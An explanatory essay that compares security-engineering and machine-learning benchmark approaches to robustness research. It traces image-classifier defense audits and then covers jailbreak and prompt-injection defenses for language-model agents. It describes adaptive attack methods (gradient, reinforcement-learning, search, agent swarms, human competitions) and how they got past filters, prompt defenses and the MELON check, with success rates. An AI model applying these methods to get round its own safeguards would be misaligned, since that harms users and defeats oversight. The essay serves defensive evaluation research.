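# Security engineering and machine learning benchmarks as two approaches to robustness research

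## What are the two cultures, and what does each take for granted?

Robustness research studies whether a machine learning system still behaves as its makers intended when someone tries to make it fail. Two communities do most of this research. Security engineers, whose trade also covers locks, ciphers and computer networks, begin by asking who might attack and with what means. Machine learning researchers, who build programs that learn a task from examples, begin with a shared test for comparing those programs. Both groups now study language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. They often disagree about what counts as evidence that such a model is safe, and much of the disagreement comes from habits each group formed before chatbots of this kind existed.

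### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

The field's broadest term is "adversarial example", which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as an input designed specifically to make a machine learning system err. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reports a harmless one from the humanoid robot iCub, whose vision system sorted pictures into 28 kinds of object. After the experimenters slightly altered the pixels in a picture of laundry detergent, the system classified it as a cup, although a person would still see detergent.

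A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do something its safeguards should prevent. A safeguard is any technical measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training the model to refuse, filtering the user's inputs or the model's outputs, or monitoring accounts. For example, if a school's homework assistant should help pupils plan essays but never write them, a pupil who finds a wording that makes it write one has found a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". Developers and governments fear misuse, which is the deliberate use of a model by its own user to cause harm. One way to gauge this danger is to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other means available to them.

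In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, and those instructions make the model act against the user's interests. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a bread recipe, and the summary ends by recommending a particular brand of flour because the website's owner hid an instruction to do so in the page.

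### Four security habits on one vault door

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined security as the mechanisms and techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it. The word "who" matters because security engineers think about people with purposes. This habit is easier to see in the design of safes than in most computing. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, judged the safe trade's models of its attackers far more sophisticated than those of computer science, and suggested that the trade's long history and fairly stable technology might explain the difference.

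Security engineering starts with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know, can access and can spend. The US General Services Administration's *Door, Vault, Security* (2000), the federal specification for doors that protect national security information, classifies break-ins by the traces they leave. A surreptitious entry leaves no trace that a qualified inspector could detect. A covert entry leaves damage that only an inspection would reveal, and a forced entry leaves damage that anyone can see. The specification also limits the equipment used in testing, allowing only tools without a motor for forced entry. Covert-entry testers may bring drills but no explosives, and must fit everything into two bags, with at most 70 kilograms of tools.

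Engineers begin with a threat model because "secure" means little until someone says against whom. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about machine learning. Without a threat model, a claim that a defense works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could tamper with the model itself. Stated limits also let a buyer see which attacks a rating leaves out. UL Standards & Engagement's *Burglary Resistant Vault Doors and Modular Panels*, an American standard for similar doors, does not cover attacks with explosives or a thermal lance (a burning metal bar), so a bank that fears those attacks needs other protection.

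Security engineers also assume that the attacker knows the design. This rule is named after the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs, who published six principles for military ciphers in 1883. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which says that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys and that everything else should be treated as public knowledge. Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". Any secret can leak, so a designer should keep few of them and make each one easy to replace. A user can change a stolen key in minutes, much faster than anyone could redesign a system that is already installed.

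The vault test follows this rule. The manufacturer supplies complete construction drawings with the sample door, and the testers have time to study the design and work out their methods before the timed test begins. In machine learning, this is called an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. The vault test is also an example of red teaming, which means testing a system by having people or programs attack it with permission.

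Planning as though a safe's drawings were public does not require publishing them, and the safe trade keeps them secret. Blaze describes secrecy as still one of the trade's central tenets, and the General Services Administration discloses its special testing techniques only to people with a need to know. In machine learning, Carlini and colleagues also allow the defender a small secret, such as random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input, provided that the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

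Security engineers treat protection as a quantity. A system's work factor is the effort, in computation, money or expert time, that an attacker needs to break it. A federal Class 5-V vault door must withstand 20 man-hours of surreptitious attack, 30 man-minutes of covert attack and 10 man-minutes of forced attack. The classes set by UL Standards & Engagement run from 15 minutes to two hours. Engineers measure resistance in time because every safe can eventually be opened, so Blaze compares safes by how long opening them should take, what resources it requires and what evidence it leaves. The owner can weigh the figure against the value of the contents and the time guards need to arrive.

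Blaze calls these ratings guidelines rather than bounds in the usual sense. A tool invented after the test could shorten the time, but the test conditions favour the attacker so heavily that a container with a forced-entry rating of zero minutes may take an hour or more to open in the field. The General Services Administration guards against new techniques by continuing to test doors it has already approved. If someone finds a way through within the rules, the agency removes the door from its list.

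The last habit is defense in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not mean the failure of all. Blaze describes a burglary safe as having an outer skin of mild steel to resist blows and prying, with barrier plates beneath it to resist more specialized tools such as drills. Many safes also contain relockers, devices that block the bolts when triggered by something consistent with an attack. On some expensive models, the maker places the relockers at random in each safe, so even an expert who knows the design has to take a slower route. Outside the safe there may be walls, an alarm and a guard. A door that resists force for ten minutes needs these other layers, and every certified federal door is labeled to show that the certificate covers only the door, not the vault around it. For AI systems, such a limited claim is written up as a safety case,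 a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

Security engineers accept standard tests. Vault doors, for example, come in fixed classes, the tests must be repeatable, and the government keeps a list of the products that passed. But testers may try any number of attack methods.

### The machine learning habits, and when an average is sound

Machine learning researchers usually compare their programs on a benchmark, which is a shared dataset with a metric and rules for scoring. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, everyone uses the same collection of images, because otherwise a higher score might come from neater handwriting rather than a better program. Everyone also uses the same metric, such as the share of digits read correctly, so that nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards. The researchers train the program on one part of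 the collection and hold back another part as the test set, since a program can memorise the images it learned from and still fail on new ones. The scores go into a ranking, and a paper that introduces a new method typically claims the best score so far. Other researchers use the ranking to see which ideas to build on, and the field has worked this way for decades.

When inputs come from a stable source, the average over a held-out test set is a very good measure. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) call this condition stationarity in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, meaning that the training data and the data the program later receives come from the same probability distribution. If the test images are also an independent random sample, the score works like an opinion poll. Suppose a program misreads 2% of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.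 The standard error is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000, or about 0.14 percentage points, so the true error rate very probably lies between 1.7% and 2.3%. This estimate doesn't require knowing which digits people will write in future. The average also weighs each kind of mistake by how often it will occur, which is what a post office sorting letters would want.

An opponent who picks the inputs breaks the stationarity assumption. In an example from Biggio and colleagues, a spammer who learns that a filter reacts to the word "cheap" writes "che4p" instead. The filter would still score as well on last year's test set, but the new spam would reach the inbox. Its designer can retrain it on the new spelling, but the spammer then looks for another. The old average misleads because the spammer changes how often each mistake occurs. A mistake that affected one message in a thousand in the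 test set may affect every message the spammer sends from then on.

Random testing is unlikely to distinguish a system that fails one time in a billion from one that never fails. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. An attacker doesn't sample at random, and may find the failure by searching for it.

The difference fits into two formulas. An ordinary benchmark estimates

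E[ L(f(x), y) ],

the expected loss L, or penalty for error, when the program f receives an input x whose right answer is y. A common measure of robustness, which Carlini and colleagues set out, is

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ],

where the maximum runs over every input x′ that the attacker may put in place of x. The threat model fixes that range, for example by ruling that no pixel may change by more than a set amount. For the ordinary average, a few hundred or a few thousand samples will often do. For the worst-case figure a tester must find the most damaging x′ for each x, and an exact search is usually out of reach. Testers run the best attacks they have, and a weak attack makes the system look stronger than it is.

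Robustness researchers who follow benchmark practice often test a defense against a static attack set, a fixed list of attack inputs written before the defense existed or without regard to it. They report an attack success rate (ASR), which may be the share of attack attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. The two rates can differ widely. If an attacker tries each of 100 requests ten times and succeeds exactly once on each, the ASR is 10% by attempts and 100% by requests.

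### From spam filters to deep learning

Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning programs, developed within the security tradition. Biggio and Roli date it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam message past a linear filter (one that adds up a weight for each word) and leave it readable. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked more generally whether machine learning can be secure, and sorted attacks into those on the training data and those on the finished system. Researchers in spam and malware detection took it for granted that they had opponents. The subject was also open to machine learning researchers, and NIPS, one of their leading conferences, held a workshop on it in 2007.

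Security researchers could also misjudge a test. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it. Their most aggressive attempt succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinear mathematics. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack could fool linear classifiers but was too simple for this one. Biggio, Roli and their colleagues then wrote an attack for nonlinear classifiers, which follows the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

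Deep learning researchers, who work with many-layered neural networks, came to the subject by a different route at about the same time. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what these networks had learned about images, so they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer. They expected to see a change in the background or in the shape of the object, but the changes were almost invisible. Many deep learning researchers then took up the problem. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years and complain that many of them rediscovered known results. Biggio and Roli have an interest in defending their own priority, but the dates of the earlier papers support them.

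These different starting points shaped the methods. Researchers studying how sensitive a network is have reason to look for the smallest input change that causes an error. An attacker who is free to change more will do so, which is why Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. They recommend plotting a classifier's accuracy against the strength of the attack. The resulting curve combines a benchmark score with a threat model, and it may show that the classifier with the higher accuracy when not under attack is the first to lose that accuracy sharply as attacks get stronger.

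Many researchers belong to both groups. Carlini and colleagues worked at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, and several were prominent deep learning researchers, but their advice on testing starts from Kerckhoffs's principle. They also give reasons for the work that don't involve attackers, such as measuring how far machines fall short of human perception. The table therefore compares habits, and a single researcher may have some from each column.

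| | Security engineering | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A threat model | A shared dataset and a metric |
| Where inputs come from | An opponent who picks them | A stable source, sampled at random |
| Test material | Any attack within the threat model | A fixed, held-out test set |
| Measure | Work factor | Average score |
| Object of the test | A system with several layers | Usually a single model or method |
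| Result | A claim limited to a stated threat | A place in a ranking |

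## What did ten years of defending image classifiers show?

After Szegedy and colleagues found that almost invisible changes to a picture could alter a network's answer, researchers spent a decade trying to build image classifiers that would resist them. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who broke many of the resulting defenses, counts more than 9,000 papers on the problem. Many of the papers used the same rules, which let other researchers check their claims.

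### The standard game

A tester takes pictures from a shared test set, often CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. The attacker may change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, and for CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255. Computers commonly store the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, so under this limit a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker knows everything about the classifier. The score, robust accuracy, is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. A picture x with the right label y counts only if

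f(x + δ) = y for every δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255,

where f is the classifier, δ is the full set of changes and δᵢ is the change to a single value.

Nobody can try every δ, so testers search for a harmful one. Most follow the gradient. They move all the pixels a little in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, trim any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat many times. A picture counts as robust if the search finds no version that the classifier gets wrong, so a published score can be too high but not too low.

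The best-known defense is adversarial training. The developer runs this same search while training the network, and trains it on the altered pictures until it labels them correctly. This usually makes the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### Two audits and a checklist

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. These were all the accepted defenses whose authors claimed they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the defense, except two that came with mathematical proofs.

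Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. An attacker can use the gradient to find small changes to a picture that increase the classifier's error. These defenses gave that search no useful direction, but pictures that fool the classifier still existed. Some made the error change in flat steps instead of smoothly, for example by rounding each brightness value to a few levels. Others added randomness, so that the gradient seemed to change at every step, or ran the picture through such a long calculation that the gradient became useless.

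Athalye and colleagues found ways to estimate the missing direction. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set. One defense resized and padded every picture at random. Its designers' strongest attack left it with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a more thorough one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran a more thorough attack that reduced accuracy to zero.

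Another team had combined rounding brightness values with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy. The audit reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% achieved by adversarial training alone. Adding rounding had weakened the classifier because the team had trained it against an attack that the rounding already disabled.

The two remaining defenses were Madry and colleagues' adversarial training and a closely related method. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either, and the Madry defense kept 47% accuracy under attack.

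In 2019 Carlini and colleagues turned such failures into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Several items check whether the attack was run properly. An attack that uses the classifier's internal workings should do better than one that doesn't, and a looser limit on pixel changes should let more attacks succeed. With a very loose limit, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If any of these checks fails, the tester has probably made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow the list blindly. They expect that some useless defenses would satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses of the time failed at least one.

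Testing habits were already improving. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defense papers that included an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They audited thirteen recent defenses from ICLR and two other leading machine learning conferences and got past all of them.

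The audit by Tramèr and colleagues lowered some defenses' accuracy much more than others'. Xiao and colleagues had claimed 50.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 for one version of their defense, and the audit reduced it to 0.16%. Another team's defense, which Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected to hold up, dropped only from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. But they did not select defenses for weakness, and they reported on every one they selected.

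Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defenses. Many of the designers had tested their own defense with an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, without rethinking the attack. Reused this way, an adaptive attack becomes part of a static set of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also state an informal theorem that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. They conclude that each new defense needs a test designed by hand.

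Security researchers made the same kind of mistake. In his talk, Carlini demonstrates an attack on a defense from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which he calls the top conference in computer security. The classifier scored 92% on ordinary pictures and about 100% on a subset of them under the designers' own attack, so the attack appeared to help the classifier. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy under attack was 5%. This is a single case that he picked to make a point, but the paper passed review at a conference of security researchers even though the warning sign was in the designers' own results.

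### Do the rules describe a real attacker?

The audits checked whether the scores were right, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked whether a correct score would matter for security. They found well over fifty recent papers that followed the standard rules, many of which cited security as their motivation, and examined the scenarios such papers used to justify the work.

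An attacker who wants to crash a self-driving car has no need to be subtle. In the most common story, someone alters a stop sign so that the car misreads it but people notice nothing, yet knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The car's designers must prepare for missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them down. In another story, malicious software slips past a detector. Its writers can change the program however they like as long as it still does its job, so they have no reason to start from a randomly chosen sample and change it only slightly.

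Gilmer and colleagues then describe attacks that do happen. In one, a person illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a system that automatically detects copyrighted video. Viewers who want to see the fight will put up with a cropped picture or a large border, so the pirate can make changes that anyone would notice. Pirates already do this, sometimes by filming a television screen. A limit on pixel changes excludes most of what they try. At the time, Gilmer and colleagues found no real system whose attacker needed to make changes that people could not detect.

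A defense can make a classifier less secure when attackers are free to choose the picture. They can submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defenses make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

They also ran a small experiment on the handwritten-digit classifier of Madry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its limit on pixel changes. They altered only the background, by as much as they liked, and left the digit easy to read. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero. A second attack, which required no knowledge of the classifier, drew a randomly placed line across the picture and took a median of six tries to cause an error. The experiment shows how narrow Madry and colleagues' claim was but does not refute it, because they had never claimed to resist such changes.

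Gilmer and colleagues conclude that greater robustness has no clear relationship to security unless researchers know what limits the attacker faces. They advise researchers either to start from a realistic threat or to present the study of small changes as a machine learning question, without appealing to security.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this. In a passage under his own name, he argues that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and exploit them repeatedly, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers appear. Carlini and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, concede that the pixel limit does not match real threats well, but defend the game as a "useful exercise". They think a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

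This defense of the benchmark is strongest when real attackers can do everything its rules allow and more. Some can do less, because the rules give the attacker full access to the classifier and control of every pixel. Low scores are also more informative than high ones. A low score is a bad sign for a system that has to catch pirated video, but a high score is little evidence of how well it would handle cropping.

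### Standardizing the attack as well as the data

Before 2020, robustness scores were hard to compare even when researchers used the same test set and the same limit on pixel changes, because each team chose and tuned its own attack. That year, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a standard attack that combines four methods and has no settings to tune. Three methods follow gradients, and the fourth only observes how the classifier's output responds to altered pictures. Each method runs only on the pictures for which the previous ones failed, so a picture counts as robust only if all four fail.

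Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. They run the attack on submitted classifiers themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. By 2021 the ranking held more than 120 evaluations. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 66.6% under perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 92.2% accuracy on unaltered images.

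For almost all the classifiers, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. Xiao and colleagues, whose defense had also failed in the 2020 audit, had reported 52.4% for one classifier, but AutoAttack found 18.50%. Even that was too high, because Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.40% with a simple adaptive attack that restarted one of AutoAttack's four methods 30 times.

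They had noticed that the method without gradients was doing much better than the other three, a warning sign in the security side's 2019 checklist. They then made the check a routine part of the benchmark by building it into AutoAttack, which now warns the user when that method lowers the score by more than 0.2 percentage points.

A standard attack can't test every kind of defense. RobustBench therefore excludes classifiers that leave the attacker without a gradient, give random answers or run a search of their own before answering. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the ranking, but they prefer reliable scores to including every kind of defense. Tramèr and colleagues add that AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many of the thirteen defenses they examined, such as those that try to detect altered pictures. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen, and it only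 partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely.

Croce and colleagues do not present AutoAttack as a replacement for adaptive testing. They invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and their ranking lists the AutoAttack score beside the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved. They also say that a good result does not guarantee safety in real use, because the threats they test may not cover all realistic ones.

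RobustML, an earlier website that collected claims about defenses, shows why Croce and colleagues did not rely on outsiders alone. It ran no standard attack and relied on volunteers to submit attacks. Too few did, and according to Croce and colleagues the site no longer gave a full picture of the field.

### What each side can claim

Security engineers can claim that the record supports their way of testing, because neither peer review nor a good automatic attack could replace a person who studied each defense and tried to break it. They can also claim that Gilmer and colleagues were right to ask about the attacker first. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up in adaptive tests, but its protection does not carry over from one threat model to another.

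Benchmark researchers can reply that their rules made the audits possible. Xiao and colleagues had named a dataset and a limit on how much each pixel could change, and had released their code. Tramèr and colleagues could therefore test the claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack, and they measured 0.16%. The ranking also helped to identify which defenses worked. In 2021, its best entries under a pixel limit were all variants of adversarial training, the method that had survived the 2018 audit. Robust classifiers are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, but the gap has since shrunk, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

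The shared score also let researchers see that progress had stalled. In Carlini's plot of the top CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, scores climbed steadily until 2020 and then levelled off over the next four years.

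## Should a defense face fixed prompts or an attacker who adapts?

By 2020, nearly every paper that proposed a defense for image classifiers included an adaptive attack, but researchers who moved on to language models mostly went back to fixed lists of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say that language-model defenses are tested worse than image defenses were a decade earlier. Designers usually ran a fixed set of attacks, or ran an automatic attack from an earlier paper with little compute and without adapting it to their own defense.

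A static attack set can expose a weak defense with little effort. If a published attack still works, the defense has failed and nobody needs a more demanding test. A low success rate is much harder to interpret, because people wrote the attacks to beat earlier models, and a newer model may resist them without any added defense. Nasr and colleagues ran one standard attack template on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with no defense around it. The template never worked, so a useless filter tested the same way would also have shown a 0% attack success rate. An attack that adapted to the model succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

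The designer may also have trained the defense on the test prompts or on similar attacks. A filter can learn the phrases that published attacks share, just as a spam filter learns the word "cheap", and miss an attack that has the same aim but different wording. In ordinary machine learning, a program that relies too heavily on its training examples is often still useful because many later inputs resemble them, but an attacker has good reason to choose inputs that don't.

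### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers use the word "adaptive" both for attackers who know how a defense works and for attackers who learn from its responses. In *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues call an attack "adapted" if a person designed it around the defense, and "self-adaptive" if it changes its own settings based on the target's responses. They automated these changes in their work on image classifiers, but thought that inventing new ways around a defense could not yet be automated.

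Attacks on MELON, a defense against prompt injection, succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defense worked. MELON protects an agent, a language model that can use tools such as email and a calendar. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the instruction for that action as coming from the material the agent was reading, and raises an alarm. Nasr and colleagues first attacked MELON with a program that used the agent's responses but had no information about the second run. The program succeeded in 76% of the scenarios, and in 95% when they gave it full details of MELON's design.

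### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve recent defenses of four kinds. Three add text to the model's instructions. Spotlighting, for example, uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Three others train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate programs that classify a model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. The last two, MELON and Data Sentinel, rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

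The study allows for three levels of access. Some attackers can read the model's internal values and compute gradients, some see its answers together with the probabilities behind them, and some see only the finished text. The attacks came from four families:

- A gradient attack used the model's internal values to choose which pieces of text to swap.
- A reinforcement learning attack trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that came closest to working. The attacking model had no safety training. It got five tries per session and 32 sessions for each test case.
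- A search attack asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to improve on earlier attempts. Another model graded each new attempt from 1 to 10, and the search stopped after 800 queries to the target.
- More than 500 people entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent respond and then try again.

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They used AgentDojo to test most of the prompt injection defenses. AgentDojo simulates an office where an agent handles email, travel bookings and messages while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. The software checks whether the agent carried out the planted task. The table gives the share of scenarios, out of at most 80, in which an attack succeeded. The static attack is AgentDojo's own template, and the adaptive one is the search attack.

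| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
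| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues report that attack success against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to above 95% with the search attack. Training the model on known attacks did not help much. Attack success against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack beat StruQ, another trained defense against prompt injection, in every case they tried. It also succeeded on 100% of the harmful requests used to test Circuit Breakers, a trained defense against jailbreaks, and 98% of those used to test RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt. With Data Sentinel, the attacker could still switch the model to a different task, which the model then performed about as accurately as an undefended one.

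PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but it also cut the share of normal tasks completed by an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% to 39%. Some of its resistance may therefore come from blocking too much, and Nasr and colleagues doubt whether that resistance would hold up if someone tuned the filter to a practical rate of false alarms.

### What the study leaves open

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large budgets because they were testing whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. A 95% success rate is so not an ordinary attacker's chance of getting through. But the attackers often needed little of their budget. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defense and 14 with Spotlighting, although queries are only one measure of an attacker's effort.

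Nasr and colleagues also warn against using their numbers to rank the defenses, because they followed each original paper's test and used different attacks. The choice of model also affects the results. Spotlighting's 1% static rate appears to come from running it on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist such attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static rate was 28%, barely below the 30% with no defense.

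The search attack's success rate against GPT-5 Mini never exceeded 81%. It fell from 75% to 47% when Nasr and colleagues added Spotlighting, a larger drop than chance would normally produce in 80 scenarios. This result fits poorly with their conclusion that defenses made of added text bring no improvement. They believe a larger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

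The study tested each defense alone. It reports that the attacks got past several guardrails at once but gives no figures, so it doesn't show whether combining imperfect defenses is worthwhile. It also left out systems in which the agent commits to a plan before reading anything untrusted, because most of the attacks could not succeed against them. The results are strong evidence against the twelve defenses as their designers had tested them, but not against every possible defense.

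### How designers have responded

Sander Schulhoff and Chawin Sitawarin, who co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, had each worked on one of the twelve defenses it tested. Schulhoff had described Prompt Sandwiching in 2024, and Sitawarin had helped design StruQ. The teams behind the other defenses don't seem to have published direct replies. Two of Meta-SecAlign's designers, Arman Zharmagambetov and Chuan Guo, also worked on an adaptive attack that appeared in the same month as *The Attacker Moves Second*. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack got past GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

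Some later papers make narrower claims. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a defense against prompt injection and claims robustness only against static attacks. It also reports a test with PISmith, a program that trains an attacker against a particular defense. The attacker received no useful feedback to learn from, and the paper does not count this result as a success for the defense.

Others have trained models on stronger attacks. Nasr and colleagues had noted that adversarial training for image models helped only when the developer searched for new attacks during training. *SecPO* (2026) describes training language models on program-optimized prompt injections. This cut the success rate of adaptive attacks to about a tenth of the rate against Meta-SecAlign. One small model averaged 47.5% on ordinary benchmarks, compared with 46.9% before any defensive training. The defense's own designers reported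 these results, and in the image audits, measured robustness often fell once outsiders wrote the attack.

### The trouble with adaptive tests

An adaptive test can also make a defense look more robust than it is if the attacker is weak. *SecOPD* (2026) reports three tests of Meta-SecAlign on the same benchmark. Static attacks succeeded on 28.9% of the examples, a basic adaptive attack on 5.5%, and PISmith on 94.0%. A designer who ran only the basic adaptive attack could have claimed to have tested the defense adaptively and reported a better score than with static attacks.

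Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much the attacker's ability matters. A swarm of 16 agents attacked a model on 100 simulated tasks, sharing notes about what worked. An attack succeeded if it made the model perform a harmless action that the user had not asked for. One comparison used three weaker Gemini models to attack Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model. None of them found a successful attack on any task within 150 attempts, so a test with only these attackers would have reported perfect resistance. When Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded on 13 tasks within 150 attempts and on 34 within the full budget of 320.

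These results describe the model without the additional protections that Google normally puts around it, which the experimenters had switched off.

Small changes in the procedure also affect the result. Kurakin and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Argon against the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in two ways, both starting with an empty list of attack strategies. When the list stayed empty, the target resisted on 35% of the tasks. When the attackers could add each successful strategy and use it on later tasks, resistance fell to 5%. In the second procedure, the outcome on one task depends partly on what the attackers learned from earlier ones, so the order of the tasks may also matter.

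Other researchers usually can't repeat a test that uses an adaptive attacker. Kurakin and colleagues found that almost nobody shares the code or the trained attacker, because of legitimate worries about misuse. They could compare their own attacker with only one openly available adaptive attacker. That one succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its usual protections on, and a version of their own succeeded in 6.

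Human competitions are even harder to repeat, because the entrants differ in skill and learn as they go. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, 29% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without Spotlighting and 44% with it. The difference may reflect who tried which challenge and how often, since Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the model so much weaker.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing defenses that check an agent's actions. The protocol specifies the tasks, measures and kinds of attack to use, and gives the attacker full knowledge of the defense's rules. This would make tests easier to compare, but a skilled tester could still find an attack that another misses.

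These problems weaken claims that a defense is strong much more than claims that it is weak. Once a tester finds a working attack, others can check it by running it again, even if they can't repeat the search that found it. A failed search leaves no attack to check. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask designers to try as hard as possible to break their own defense, and to treat failure to break it as the best result a test can give, not as proof that the defense is strong.

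### Why images were easier to attack automatically

Researchers who attacked image classifiers had to adapt their code to each new defense, but they could then run a program that took little compute and found harmful changes far better than any person. The program could follow the gradient because a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. Text doesn't allow such small changes, and replacing one word with another can alter a model's answer in ways that are hard to predict.

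Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all, to write about 20 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with TAP, in which one language model writes attacks and revises them after seeing the target's response. Against a small open model, GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts and TAP in 45.2%, even though only GCG had access to the model's internal values.

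Hofer and colleagues also found that TAP's success depended on which model wrote the attacks. More capable models wrote better attacks, but models with safety training sometimes refused to write them. Attacks the team optimized on small open models did not work on GPT-5. Language-model researchers therefore have no close equivalent of AutoAttack, the standard attack on image classifiers.

In 2025 people were still ahead of automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues compared the competition's entrants with their own search attack on 29 scenarios that both had tried. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people because it sets a crowd, often of hundreds, against a single run of the program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

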